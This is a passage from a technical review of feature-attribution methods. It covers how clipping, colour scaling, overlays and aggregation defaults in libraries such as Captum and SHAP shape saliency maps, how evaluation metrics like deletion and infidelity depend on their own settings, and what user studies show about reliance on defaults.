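### Clipping extreme scores

A few very large scores can leave the rest of a map almost blank, so Smilkov and colleagues capped scores at the 99th percentile. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that an unclipped map can show little more than a single bright pixel. It also notes that Simonyan and colleagues did not say how they normalized their maps.

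Captum's `outlier_perc` setting, which defaults to 2, determines the top of the colour scale. The code sorts the absolute scores, adds them up from the smallest, and uses the score at which the running total reaches 98 per cent of the sum. The 2 per cent is therefore a share of the total attribution, not of the pixels, although the setting is easy to mistake for a cap at the 98th percentile.

Suppose a map has 995 pixels with a score of 1 and five with a score of 100.

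| Rule | Top of the colour scale | Strength of the 995 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100 | 1% |
| Captum's default | 100 | 1% |
| 99.9th percentile | 100 | 1% |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 100% |

The first three rules show five dots on an almost white background, and the last shows a solid block of colour.

Captum's default clips nothing when a single pixel holds more than 2 per cent of the total score, although clipping is most needed for outliers this large. A pixel reaches that share at about 1,000 times the average score in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but at only 16 times the average in a 28 by 28 image of a digit. On a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, the default never clips anything because the strongest cell always holds at least 1/49 of the total, which is just over 2 per cent.

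Clipping low scores can make a map look more focused. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) gives every score below the 80th percentile the lowest colour and every score above the 99th the highest. Four fifths of each map is therefore blank, even if the network used the whole image.

### One scale per image or one for all

After clipping, software maps the scores to a range of colours. Most plotting functions do this separately for each image, for example by dividing by the largest absolute score:

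$$m_i = \frac{a_i}{\max_j |a_j|}$$

Multiplying all attributions by the same positive number leaves $m_i$ unchanged, so a map whose largest score is 0.001 can look identical to one whose largest score is 10. Captum prints a warning that the result may mislead, but only if the top of the scale is below 0.00001. It shows no colour bar by default, and the optional bar displays the rescaled values rather than the original scores.

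Scaling from the minimum to the maximum can also exaggerate small differences in a nearly flat map. If all scores lie between 0.50 and 0.52, this scaling spreads them over the full colour range, so the network appears to have relied on a few regions and ignored others. Dividing by the maximum instead would give values between 0.96 and 1, which look like an even colour.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) shows one LRP explanation scaled by either the maximum or the 99th percentile, taken from either that explanation alone or a whole set. It recommends the 99th percentile of the set, because maps scaled separately look equally important even when their scores differ drastically. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) maps where a network detects a chosen concept. It also uses fixed limits, which it estimates from images with the concept and random images.

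A common scale can hide detail, as the developers of InterpretML found with heatmaps for simpler, directly readable models. Their early releases scaled each plot separately. According to InterpretML's *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps*, many users overestimated weak effects when every plot had bright colours, so the developers switched to one scale for all plots. A user then complained that the detail had become hard to see, and the developers conceded that they might have overcorrected. This evidence comes from user support, not an experiment, but it illustrates how separate scaling can make weak effects look strong.

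In a 2024 copy of SHAP's code on Snyk, the image plot function uses one colour scale for all panels in a plot, with its maximum set at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute scores. Readers can therefore compare the maps for several classes within a plot, but not between plots. In *introduce max_val parameter in image plot* on GitHub, a user who wanted to follow one image through training proposed a fixed maximum because the colours changed meaning at every step. SHAP's current documentation for the function lists no such setting.

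### Colours, overlays and enlargement

The table compares default image plots in four libraries.

| Library | Channels | Signs | Colour scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Sums them | Dropped after summing | White to blue, from zero to the clipped maximum |
| SHAP | Sums them | Kept | Blue to red, symmetric around zero |
| Zennit | Left to the user | Kept | Blue, white, red, from minimum to maximum |
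| DIANNA | Left to the user | Kept | Blue, white, red, from minimum to maximum |

On a blue-white-red scale, Zennit's default puts white at the midpoint between the smallest and largest scores, although readers may assume that white means zero. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* demonstrates this with scores from −0.5 to 1, where the default creates "the illusion of a shifted center". The midpoint is 0.25, so a pixel with a score of 0.1 appears pale blue, as if it counted against the class. Setting `symmetric=True` puts white at zero, and the guide recommends it for signed scores.

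DIANNA, a library for scientific users, has the same default. Its developers noticed the effect with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and produces only positive scores. In *Ranges of output values of different explainers and visualization of relevances* (elboyran, 2024), a developer asked why the maps still contained blue. One reply was that scores close to 0 should count as negative, and a later one was that the average score isn't necessarily neutral. Users are unlikely to know what blue means when the developers had to debate it.

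Overlays mix the scores with the photograph. Captum's blended display puts a half-transparent heatmap over a grey copy of the image, so the same score looks darker on a black dog than on snow. Its masked display multiplies each pixel by its rescaled score. A black pixel stays black whatever its score, so the display hides the importance of black pixels, as input times gradient does, even if the attribution method doesn't.

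Grad-CAM maps also need enlarging. Stretching a 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels turns 49 numbers into 50,176. Without smoothing, each cell becomes a visible 32 by 32 pixel square. Smoothing merges these squares into a rounded patch whose edge can seem to follow an object, but the interpolation alone determines the patch's shape between cells. The ELI5 library uses Lanczos interpolation by default, which can overshoot near sharp changes and create faint rings.

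### From embeddings to words

The channel problem is larger in text models. Gradient methods return one score for each dimension of a token's embedding, which has 768 dimensions in the base version of BERT. Let $u_k$ be the score for dimension $k$ of a $d$-dimensional embedding.

| Reduction | Formula | Keeps the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k u_k$ | Yes |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}$ | No |
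| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k \lvert u_k \rvert$ | No |

Cancellation can be severe with so many dimensions. If 768 scores have the same size and random signs, the magnitude of their sum is typically about 1/28 of the sum of their absolute values.

*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) compares the L2 norm, the sum, and the dot product of gradient and embedding (input times gradient, summed over the dimensions). Its formula for the L2 norm omits the square root, which doesn't change the ranking but exaggerates the contrast. Pixel A in the earlier example would be ten times as strong as pixel B instead of three times. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations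 to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) describes a third convention, the mean absolute value, which Li and colleagues suggested in 2016.

The best evidence for one reduction, the L2 norm, comes from Bastings and colleagues. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) reports that they found the L2 norm of the gradient most faithful for finding lexical shortcuts (words that give away the label) in BERT. This supports using the norm to find which words matter, but it cannot show whether a word counts for or against the class.

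Many tokens are only parts of words, so their scores need merging too. Suppose a model splits "unbelievable" into three tokens that score 0.2 each, while "good" is a single token that scores 0.4. Adding the scores gives "unbelievable" 0.6 and ranks it above "good", while averaging gives it 0.2 and ranks it below. Adding preserves completeness but favours words that the tokenizer splits.

Captum's text display cuts scores off at −1 and 1 instead of rescaling them as its image display does, so words with scores of 1.2 and 5 get the same green. It also gives a score of −1 a paler colour than a score of 1, which makes evidence against the class look slightly weaker.

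### Time spans in speech

When a speech model receives 16,000 measurements per second, explaining its output for a few seconds of sound produces tens of thousands of scores. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether grouping these scores makes explanations more stable. They fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 on each task with nine random seeds. The tasks were identifying the speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and recognizing the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99 per cent on every task.

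For each of the 36 pairs of networks, they measured the share of the top 20 per cent of features that the two explanations had in common. Chance alone gives about 0.2. Without grouping, most combinations of method and input stayed below 0.6, and LIME was often barely above chance. The best result was a median of about 0.7, for Integrated Gradients on the gender task with the output of the model's first layers treated as the input.

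Grouping the scores had little effect on agreement. Shen and colleagues compared ungrouped scores with sums over 20-millisecond frames and averages over whole words, and agreement on the spoken commands never exceeded 0.6. They had expected grouping to smooth out small variations, but it can do so only if the variations within a word are largely independent. Adding signed scores can also cancel the signal along with the noise.

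Choosing words as the units before computing attributions has a different effect from averaging over words afterwards. When LIME and Feature Ablation altered whole words from the start, agreement on the commands was much higher, although it was lower for location than for action and object. Agreement did not become consistently reliable for gender or speaker, where the evidence is probably spread over the whole recording.

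The comparison has two limits. Low agreement may come from the networks rather than the explanation method, as with Watson and colleagues' retrained networks. Shen and colleagues write that all four methods return positive and negative scores, but Captum's Saliency does so only with `abs=False`, and they don't mention that setting. If they used absolute values, no scores would cancel in the sums for Saliency.

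### A use in which aggregation mattered less

The strongest counterexample to Alber's pictures comes from October 2026. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, trained a separate classifier for each of 40 combinations of image generator and dataset to tell real images from generated ones. They computed Integrated Gradients for many images, added the absolute scores over the colour channels, took the median over the pixels, and averaged the medians. This gives one number $s$ per generator, which they combined with the classifier's accuracy $a$:

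$$\mathrm{SAS} = a + a^{100}(1 - s)$$

The score should be low for generators whose images people often mistake for real ones. Ristori and colleagues also replaced the median with seven other ways of aggregating the map: the sum, the mean, the minimum, the maximum, entropy, and the L1 and L2 norms. The table shows the score's correlation with the human error rate for each of the eight.

| Dataset | With the median | Weakest of the eight | Strongest of the eight |
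|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | −0.77 | −0.57 (L2 norm) | −0.78 (minimum and entropy) |
| ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.45 (entropy) | −0.69 (median) |
| FFHQ | −0.90 | −0.62 (entropy) | −0.90 (median) |
| LSUN Bedroom | −0.96 | −0.87 (maximum) | −0.96 (median) |

All 32 correlations are negative, so the main conclusion holds for every aggregation. Ristori and colleagues write that all of them are significant, but they mark only 28 as significant in their table. The four exceptions are entropy on FFHQ, and entropy, the mean and the maximum on ImageNet.

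This robustness doesn't carry over to reading a single saliency map. The score averages over many images and discards the location of the evidence, which someone looking at a map wants to know. The standard formula also drops the signs before adding the channels, so pixel A could not vanish. Part of the stability comes from the accuracy term, which is the same for every aggregation. At an accuracy of 95 per cent, $a^{100}$ is only 0.006, so if $s$ lies between 0 and 1, the saliency map has almost no influence on that generator's score.

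Changing the attribution method made a larger difference. GradientSHAP and SmoothGrad also gave strong correlations, but Grad-CAM and two related methods generally did not. Ristori and colleagues attribute this to the coarse maps these methods produce, typically 7 by 7 cells, which tended to highlight similar central regions regardless of which generator produced the images. The coarse maps worked better on CIFAR10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

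## Evaluation metrics and their own default settings

When different settings produce different maps, one option is to score each map for faithfulness and keep the best, but the scoring software also has its own settings. *EEG-Xplain* recommends choosing by faithfulness score when attribution methods disagree about a model of brain recordings.

### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

The deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. If $x^{(i)}$ is the input after $i$ replacements and $d$ the number of features, the score is

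$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)$$

In the deletion test, a low score is good because the output should fall quickly when the important features are removed first. The insertion test starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the real features in the same order, so a high score is good.

For example, the model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ outputs 3.9 when pixel 1 is 0.7 and pixel 2 is 0.9. If black (0) replaces deleted pixels, deleting pixel 1 first gives outputs of 1.8 and then 0, which add up to a score of 1.8. Deleting pixel 2 first gives a score of 2.1. Lower scores are better on this test, so it ranks an explanation that puts pixel 1 first above one that puts pixel 2 first.

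Infidelity checks whether the attributions $\Phi$ predict how the output responds to a random change $I$ in the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I \Bigl[ \bigl( I^{\top} \Phi - \bigl( f(x) - f(x - I) \bigr) \bigr)^2 \Bigr]$$

Zero is a perfect score. In the example, the gradient (3, 2) has an infidelity of zero for every $I$. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives (2.1, 1.8), which is also exact, but its infidelity is above zero. Lowering pixel 1 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3, but these attributions predict a drop of 0.21. In this form, explanations that measure sensitivity score better on infidelity than those that measure contribution.

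The size of the change matters too, because the error is squared. Lowering pixel 1 by 0.1 gives Integrated Gradients a squared error of 0.0081, and lowering it by 1 gives 0.81.

### One image, four implementations

Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, tested whether such a metric gives the same values in different libraries. They surveyed 17 toolkits with 86 metrics and chose infidelity because it had the most implementations (four). They left out the XAI-Bench implementation because its required input format was not specified. They used three methods to explain a network's prediction for a single handwritten digit, then computed infidelity with the metric's original code and three libraries, all at default settings. The last column, calculated from their values, is the Saliency score divided by the Integrated Gradients score.

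| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |

All four implementations rank the methods in the same order, but the size of the differences between methods varies. Saliency scores about 30 per cent worse than Integrated Gradients with Captum's implementation and 216 times worse with Quantus's.

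Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the default perturbation functions, which generate the random changes $I$. Larger changes alone could produce much of it. In a linear model, changes 143 times as large would turn a score of 1.21 into roughly 24,780. But the functions must differ in more than size, because no single factor converts one row of scores into another. From the original code to Quantus, the score for Integrated Gradients grows about 20,000-fold and the score for Saliency about 535,000-fold.

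The agreement on ranking is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only one image and three methods, two of them closely related. Infidelity is an average over random draws, so the 3 per cent gap between Integrated Gradients and GradientShap in Quantus could be chance. Saliency's last place may also be partly due to a default. The maps came from Quantus, which reuses attribution code from Captum and other libraries, and Captum's Saliency takes absolute values by default. For $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, this changes the gradient from (3, −2), which has zero infidelity, to (3, 2), whose infidelity is above zero.

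Peter and colleagues found ROC-AUC to be consistent between Quantus and time_interpret. The metric needs a mask that marks the truly relevant points, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant point has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Computing it requires no replacement value or noise, so the two implementations had few ways to differ. The result is therefore compatible with the infidelity test, and it provides little information about metrics that alter the input.

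### The value that replaces deleted pixels

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, showed that the value used to replace pixels can change which attribution method ranks first. They scored four attribution methods, and an edge detector that ignores the network, on a small network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Input times gradient ranked first when they replaced the most relevant pixels with the dataset's mean colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours.

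Reversing the order of deletion had a larger effect. When the least relevant pixels are deleted first, a good explanation should keep the output high for as long as possible. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, scored best on this test, and input times gradient scored worst. An explanation can therefore get a top score without containing any information about the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps assign low relevance to large areas of even colour, where replacing pixels with the mean colour removes little information.

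*Back to the Baseline*, by Picard and colleagues, is the most thorough study of the problem. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, and varied only what replaced the deleted pixels. The 11 options included noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images with part of their frequency content removed. How the methods ranked on the deletion metric depended heavily on which option was used. The ranking was similarly unstable with a vision transformer.

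Insertion rankings were much steadier, but they reflect a stable property of the maps other than faithfulness. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from the images the network normally processes. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far outside that range, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion starts from an image with no real content, so it gives the best score to whichever method brings the image back to normal in the fewest steps.

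An earlier proposal, Symmetric Relevance Gain, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to make the result depend less on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 replacements and 12 methods on 14,000 explanations, and its rankings still changed with the replacement. They think the proposal looked stable at first because its inventors had not tried replacements that remove a lot of information.

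The instability occurs even with linear models. Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score when the metric replaces deleted features with zero. They also state that the gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal if the metric instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature.

The second statement has the wrong sign, because such noise raises each pixel by 0.5 on average. It would hold for noise that lowers pixels on average. In the two-pixel example, changing pixel 1 first, the order given by the gradient, produces average outputs of 5.4 and 6.4, which sum to 11.8. Changing pixel 2 first produces 4.9 and 6.4, which sum to 11.3, a better score. The main point still holds, because with either kind of noise the score depends only on the weights. With zero as the replacement, the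 score depends on weight times pixel value, so the choice of replacement determines which quantity the metric rewards.

### When the attribution and the metric share a baseline

In a linear model, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $x_i'$ lowers the output by $w_i (x_i - x_i')$, which is also the Integrated Gradients attribution for that pixel with baseline $x'$. Integrated Gradients therefore gets the best possible deletion score whenever it uses the same baseline as the metric. The next table shows this for the two-pixel example, with grey at 0.5.

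| Explanation | Attributions | Deletion score, black | Deletion score, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 2.1 and 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, grey baseline | 0.6 and 0.8 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

Each explanation outscores the others when the metric uses that explanation's baseline. Someone who uses the deletion test to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients will therefore pick the value that the metric's programmer chose.

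Using a different baseline for the metric doesn't solve the problem. A metric with a grey baseline gives a lower score to an explanation computed with a black baseline, even though that explanation is exact for black. In deep networks the match between explanation and metric is no longer exact, and Picard and colleagues say the coupling is much harder to trace there. They ran every attribution method with the default settings of Xplique, whose Integrated Gradients uses a zero baseline. Some of the changes in their rankings may therefore reflect how closely each metric's replacement value matched a method's default baseline.

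### Two incompatible remedies

Picard and colleagues propose searching for a neutral image for each network and replacing deleted pixels with pixels from that image. To keep the image natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes appear. The resulting images differed greatly among nine networks. The search may not find the best image. Even if it does, checking whether the resulting metric ranks attribution methods correctly would require knowing the right ranking.

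They insist that the replacement not depend on the photograph. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model that fills in the deleted snow would probably generate more snow, so the evidence would stay in the picture and a correct explanation would score badly.

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) take the opposite view and use such a generative model, because deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels can change a prediction while most of the picture remains visible. In their tests on four networks, the standard metrics often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones.

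Their metric uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the 10 to 50 per cent most relevant patches as the network's second choice of class. A map scores only if the prediction switches to that class. Naming another class makes the generator less likely to restore the original evidence, though it could still paint, for example, a different dog in the same snow.

The repainting metric also changes which method ranks first on convolutional networks, from SmoothGrad under the standard metrics to Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues argue that the standard metrics favour SmoothGrad's scattered pixels because deletion creates unnatural images. Their own metric may instead favour coarse methods such as Grad-CAM, because it averages every map into patches before repainting. It does this because the generator handles isolated pixels badly. In a user study, their ranking matched human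 preferences better than the standard ones did. However, people cannot see what a network computes, so their preferences are better evidence that a map is convincing than that it is faithful.

### A benchmark with fixed settings

Another response is to fix every setting, so that all methods are at least tested in the same way. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for tabular data with eight datasets, 16 trained models, six attribution methods and public leaderboards. It fixes the seeds as well as the settings, for example 500 samples for SHAP and 1,000 for LIME. Anyone can add a method and compare it under the same conditions, which is an improvement over papers that each use their own.

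For logistic regression, the benchmark treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. The table shows results on HELOC, a dataset of home-loan applicants. Feature agreement is averaged over every number of top features. PGI is the average change in the predicted probability when the metric adds noise to the top-ranked features, and a higher PGI is better.

| Method | Feature agreement | Spearman correlation | PGI |
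|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Input times gradient | 0.205 | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

In a linear model, SHAP returns each coefficient times the feature's distance from its background average. It does not estimate the coefficients themselves, so comparing its output with them makes it look barely better than chance. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to the coefficients, so it gets a perfect score by definition.

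Integrated Gradients gets a perfect feature agreement score of 1.000 because Agarwal and colleagues set `multiply_by_inputs` to false, which makes the method return the average gradient. With Captum's default of true and a zero baseline, each attribution would be proportional to the coefficient times the feature value. This would produce the same ranking as input times gradient, so feature agreement should fall to 0.205.

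PGI doesn't use the coefficients as a reference, but it leans the same way. If the metric adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features in a set $K$, a linear model's output changes on average by

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in K} w_i^2}$$

The feature values don't appear, so the gradient's ranking is the best possible. Both kinds of metric in the table reward sensitivity, so they aren't independent evidence against SHAP. A metric that replaced features with their averages would favour SHAP in a linear model, for the same reason that a metric that replaces pixels with black favours explanations computed with a black baseline.

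The benchmark's settings can also differ between its code and its published experiments. The perturbation code has a default noise level of 0.05, but the experiments use 0.1. By the formula, the higher noise level doubles PGI in a linear model.

### Tuning an explanation to a metric

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, go further than a benchmark and let a metric choose the settings. Their framework, AutoXAI, searches for the explanation method and settings with the highest weighted score

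$$A = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q \, s_q$$

where $s_q$ is the rescaled result of metric $q$, $w_q$ the weight the user gives it, and $c$ the number of metrics. In one experiment, they tuned LIME and Kernel SHAP for a neural network that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. The weights were 1 for robustness to small input changes, 2 for fidelity (low infidelity) and 0.5 for brevity. AutoXAI searched over the number of features to show, the number of samples and, for SHAP, the feature selection rule.

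This saves users from accepting a poor default they never examined and makes their priorities explicit, but the result can depend on those priorities. The published extract from the ranking includes three LIME settings, which show one, three and five features.

| Features shown | Robustness | Fidelity | Brevity | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
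| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

With a brevity weight of 0.5, the explanation with the lowest fidelity ranks first. Lowering the weight to 0.45 would put the three-feature version first, and a weight of zero would reverse the order. Cugny and colleagues warn that an explanation with few features can hide a bias in the model. If a model relies most on income and second most on ethnicity, the one-feature explanation includes only income.

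All the SHAP settings in the published ranking for this dataset scored far below LIME, mainly on fidelity. Cugny and colleagues suspect that the network makes little use of relationships between features, or uses them differently from how SHAP detects them. A simpler explanation is that their version of infidelity adds uniform noise around the input, which favours slopes over contributions, so even exact SHAP values would score badly in a linear model.

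Tuning also tends to select scores inflated by chance, because the search keeps the highest of many noisy scores. AutoXAI shortens the infidelity calculation from 11.84 to 0.35 seconds by stopping early and reusing earlier results, but this raises the standard deviation of the score from 0.06 to 0.6.

The choice of target can do more harm than the noise. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares explanations of heart recordings with experts' annotations. For each kind of input, it selects the attribution method and the way of handling positive and negative values that together give the highest average Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. It then compares only these combinations, so that a poor configuration doesn't put any tool at a disadvantage.

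That is fair to the tools, but it selects for agreement with cardiologists. If a network relied on an artefact in the recordings, the most faithful explanation would highlight the artefact, and the selection would tend to discard that explanation. The study also computes its confidence intervals after making this selection, apparently on the same patients, so the intervals don't account for the selection's uncertainty.

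### Comparisons within one configuration

Le and colleagues advise against comparing metric values from different toolkits but say that comparisons within a toolkit are still valuable. Their table supports this, since the three methods rank in the same order in all four implementations. However, Picard and colleagues ran all their experiments in a single library, and the deletion ranking still changed with the replacement value, so the whole configuration has to stay fixed, not just the library.

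Comparing maps under one configuration shows which best meets a specific criterion, such as identifying the pixels whose blackening lowers the score. That criterion is sometimes the right one, as it is for an engineer worried about dead camera pixels, which appear black. The comparison is most useful when the candidates estimate the same quantity, such as LRP maps from one network before and after a bug fix. It is least useful for choosing between a gradient and a SHAP value, because the configuration already determines which of the two quantities counts as correct.

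The method with the best average score may not give the most faithful explanation for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. A doctor or loan officer judging one prediction therefore cannot rely on average scores to choose a method.

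## What a default setting tells users, and what should be reported

Evaluation scores rarely settle which settings to use for a single prediction, so many users probably leave them as the library supplies them. Some researchers doubt that libraries should offer convenient defaults at all. Müller and colleagues, who measured how attributions vary between reruns, call choosing default values "de facto impossible". Spelled out, the argument against convenient defaults is:

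1. Many users keep the default.
2. They read it as a recommendation from the developers, so they don't check it.
3. No single value suits every model.
4. Therefore, some users get misleading maps without a warning.

### Whether users keep the defaults

Researchers often run explanation software at its default settings, as Le and colleagues, Picard and colleagues, and Chockler and colleagues did. This gives other researchers a common starting point. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, keeps the default training settings of its scikit-learn models for "easier reproducibility". Keeping the defaults makes results easier to reproduce only if readers also know the software version.

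Nobody seems to have counted how many other users change a default setting. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) reviewed 187 papers that apply explanation methods and found that most never evaluate the method they use. Someone who doesn't evaluate an explanation has little reason to adjust its settings, but this is only indirect evidence that users keep the defaults.

There also seems to be no audit of how often papers state the library, its version and the explanation settings. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of models for patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that report an explanation method, most often SHAP. Most of the studies it covers share neither code nor a usable model, so readers usually can't look up settings that the papers leave out.

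Forum questions show where users get stuck. In *From Questions to Insights*, Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025) sorted 663 Stack Overflow questions, mainly about SHAP and LIME, into seven challenges. They also asked 52 practitioners which challenge most affected their use of these methods.

| Challenge | Share of questions | Questions without any answer | Practitioners most affected by it |
|---|---|---|---|
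| Model integration | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Visualization and plotting | 30% | 36% | 6% |
| Compatibility | 20% | 41% | 8% |
| Installation | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Performance and resources | 7% | 44% | 10% |
| Disagreement | 2% | 21% | 37% |
| Data transformation | 2% | 70% | 6% |

Disagreement between explanations accounts for only 14 questions, yet 42 per cent of the practitioners rated it extremely severe, more than for any other challenge. (The paper's abstract lists disagreement among the most prevalent challenges, which contradicts its own counts.) Roy and colleagues suggest that users first struggle to get the software running and notice conflicting explanations later. Users are probably also less likely to ask about a misleading map, because it looks like a normal result, than about an error message that stops their work. The low number of questions is therefore poor evidence that misleading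 maps are rare.

The disagreement category also covers more than conflicts between methods. Roy and colleagues' example is a question about whether a neural network and a random forest should rank variables the same way, which concerns two models. None of the seven challenges is specifically about settings, so we can't tell from the study how many of the conflicts came from defaults.

Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the black box*, included two more Stack Exchange forums, for artificial intelligence and data science. They combined automatic topic modelling with manual sorting and arrived at six categories:

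- troubleshooting (38 per cent)
- feature interpretation (20 per cent)
- visualisation (14 per cent)
- model analysis (14 per cent)
- concepts and applications (7 per cent)
- data management (6 per cent)

Some users ask about configuration on these forums, where "Model Misconfiguration and Usage Errors" is one of the largest subtopics. Many questions about LRP and gradient-based methods had no accepted answer, so users who have to choose among LRP's backward rules may get little help there.

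### Whether users read defaults as advice

The most direct evidence that users take a default for a considered choice is a remark by one data scientist. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or InterpretML. One SHAP user wondered why the plots showed log-odds, the model's score before it is converted into a probability, and concluded, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason." Log-odds are SHAP's default output for that kind of model. Another participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

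Two remarks can't show how most users think, but participants in the study also questioned little of what they saw. Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the task, five of them through the data. For example, they replaced the age of 10 per cent of the high earners with the average, 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

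In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and considered the model about as ready for deployment. If data scientists overlook a scrambled explanation, they are unlikely to notice a poor baseline.

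Experienced users seem more likely to ask about settings. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 23 data scientists using SHAP on Titanic passenger data. The 11 novices treated SHAP's plots as ground truth, while the 12 experts asked how SHAP calculates its values and what its settings do. One expert hesitated to base decisions on the plots without knowing the settings behind them. However, the researchers separated novices from experts mainly by an AI literacy test, and all the participants were between 21 and 30.

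The novices also answered more questions about the data and model correctly (81 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the experts). With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight SHAP users said the plots' inconsistent scaling had misled them, because SHAP drew long bars even when every feature contributed little. These eight also scored higher on one of the assignments, so less careful participants may have been misled without noticing.

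The choice of plot doesn't always matter, though. Collaris, Liang and Willemsen tested three ways of displaying attributions in two experiments with 546 participants. Bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, which stack the contributions step by step. Force plots, which place positive and negative contributions against each other on one line, seemed to work worse. Participants' skills and experience made no difference to these results.

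Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability*, interviewed 14 practitioners, who often named the lack of standard approaches as an obstacle. Without a standard, practitioners may rely on a popular library's default instead, but this is an inference.

### Whether one value can suit every model

A high step or sample count can be safe for all networks, but no single count is efficient for all of them. Müller and colleagues found that some networks needed up to twelve times as many steps or samples as others. For the rest of their study, they used the same values for all 270 networks: 100 samples for SmoothGrad, 200 steps for Integrated Gradients, and 300 samples for LIME and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP still varied a lot on the news articles, but more samples would reduce that variation.

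Users cannot make a baseline, target output or LRP rule safe by choosing a larger value. Attributions computed with a black baseline measure something different from those computed with a grey one, and a value of γ that suits a VGG network can be far too low for a transformer.

*High Per Parameter* (2022) examined 26 learning algorithms and found that for many of them, tuning brings little improvement on average, although the defaults may perform poorly on some datasets. If explanation settings behave similarly, defaults would serve most users well and a minority badly. That minority may find the problem harder to notice than people who train models, who can check test accuracy. As *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* points out, no single metric measures the overall quality of an explanation.

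Changing a default also doesn't always help. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) quadrupled the size of SHAP's background set and found no significant change in how well the attributions matched relationships in the data. This result is weaker evidence about whether a larger set makes the attributions reflect the model better or vary less between runs.

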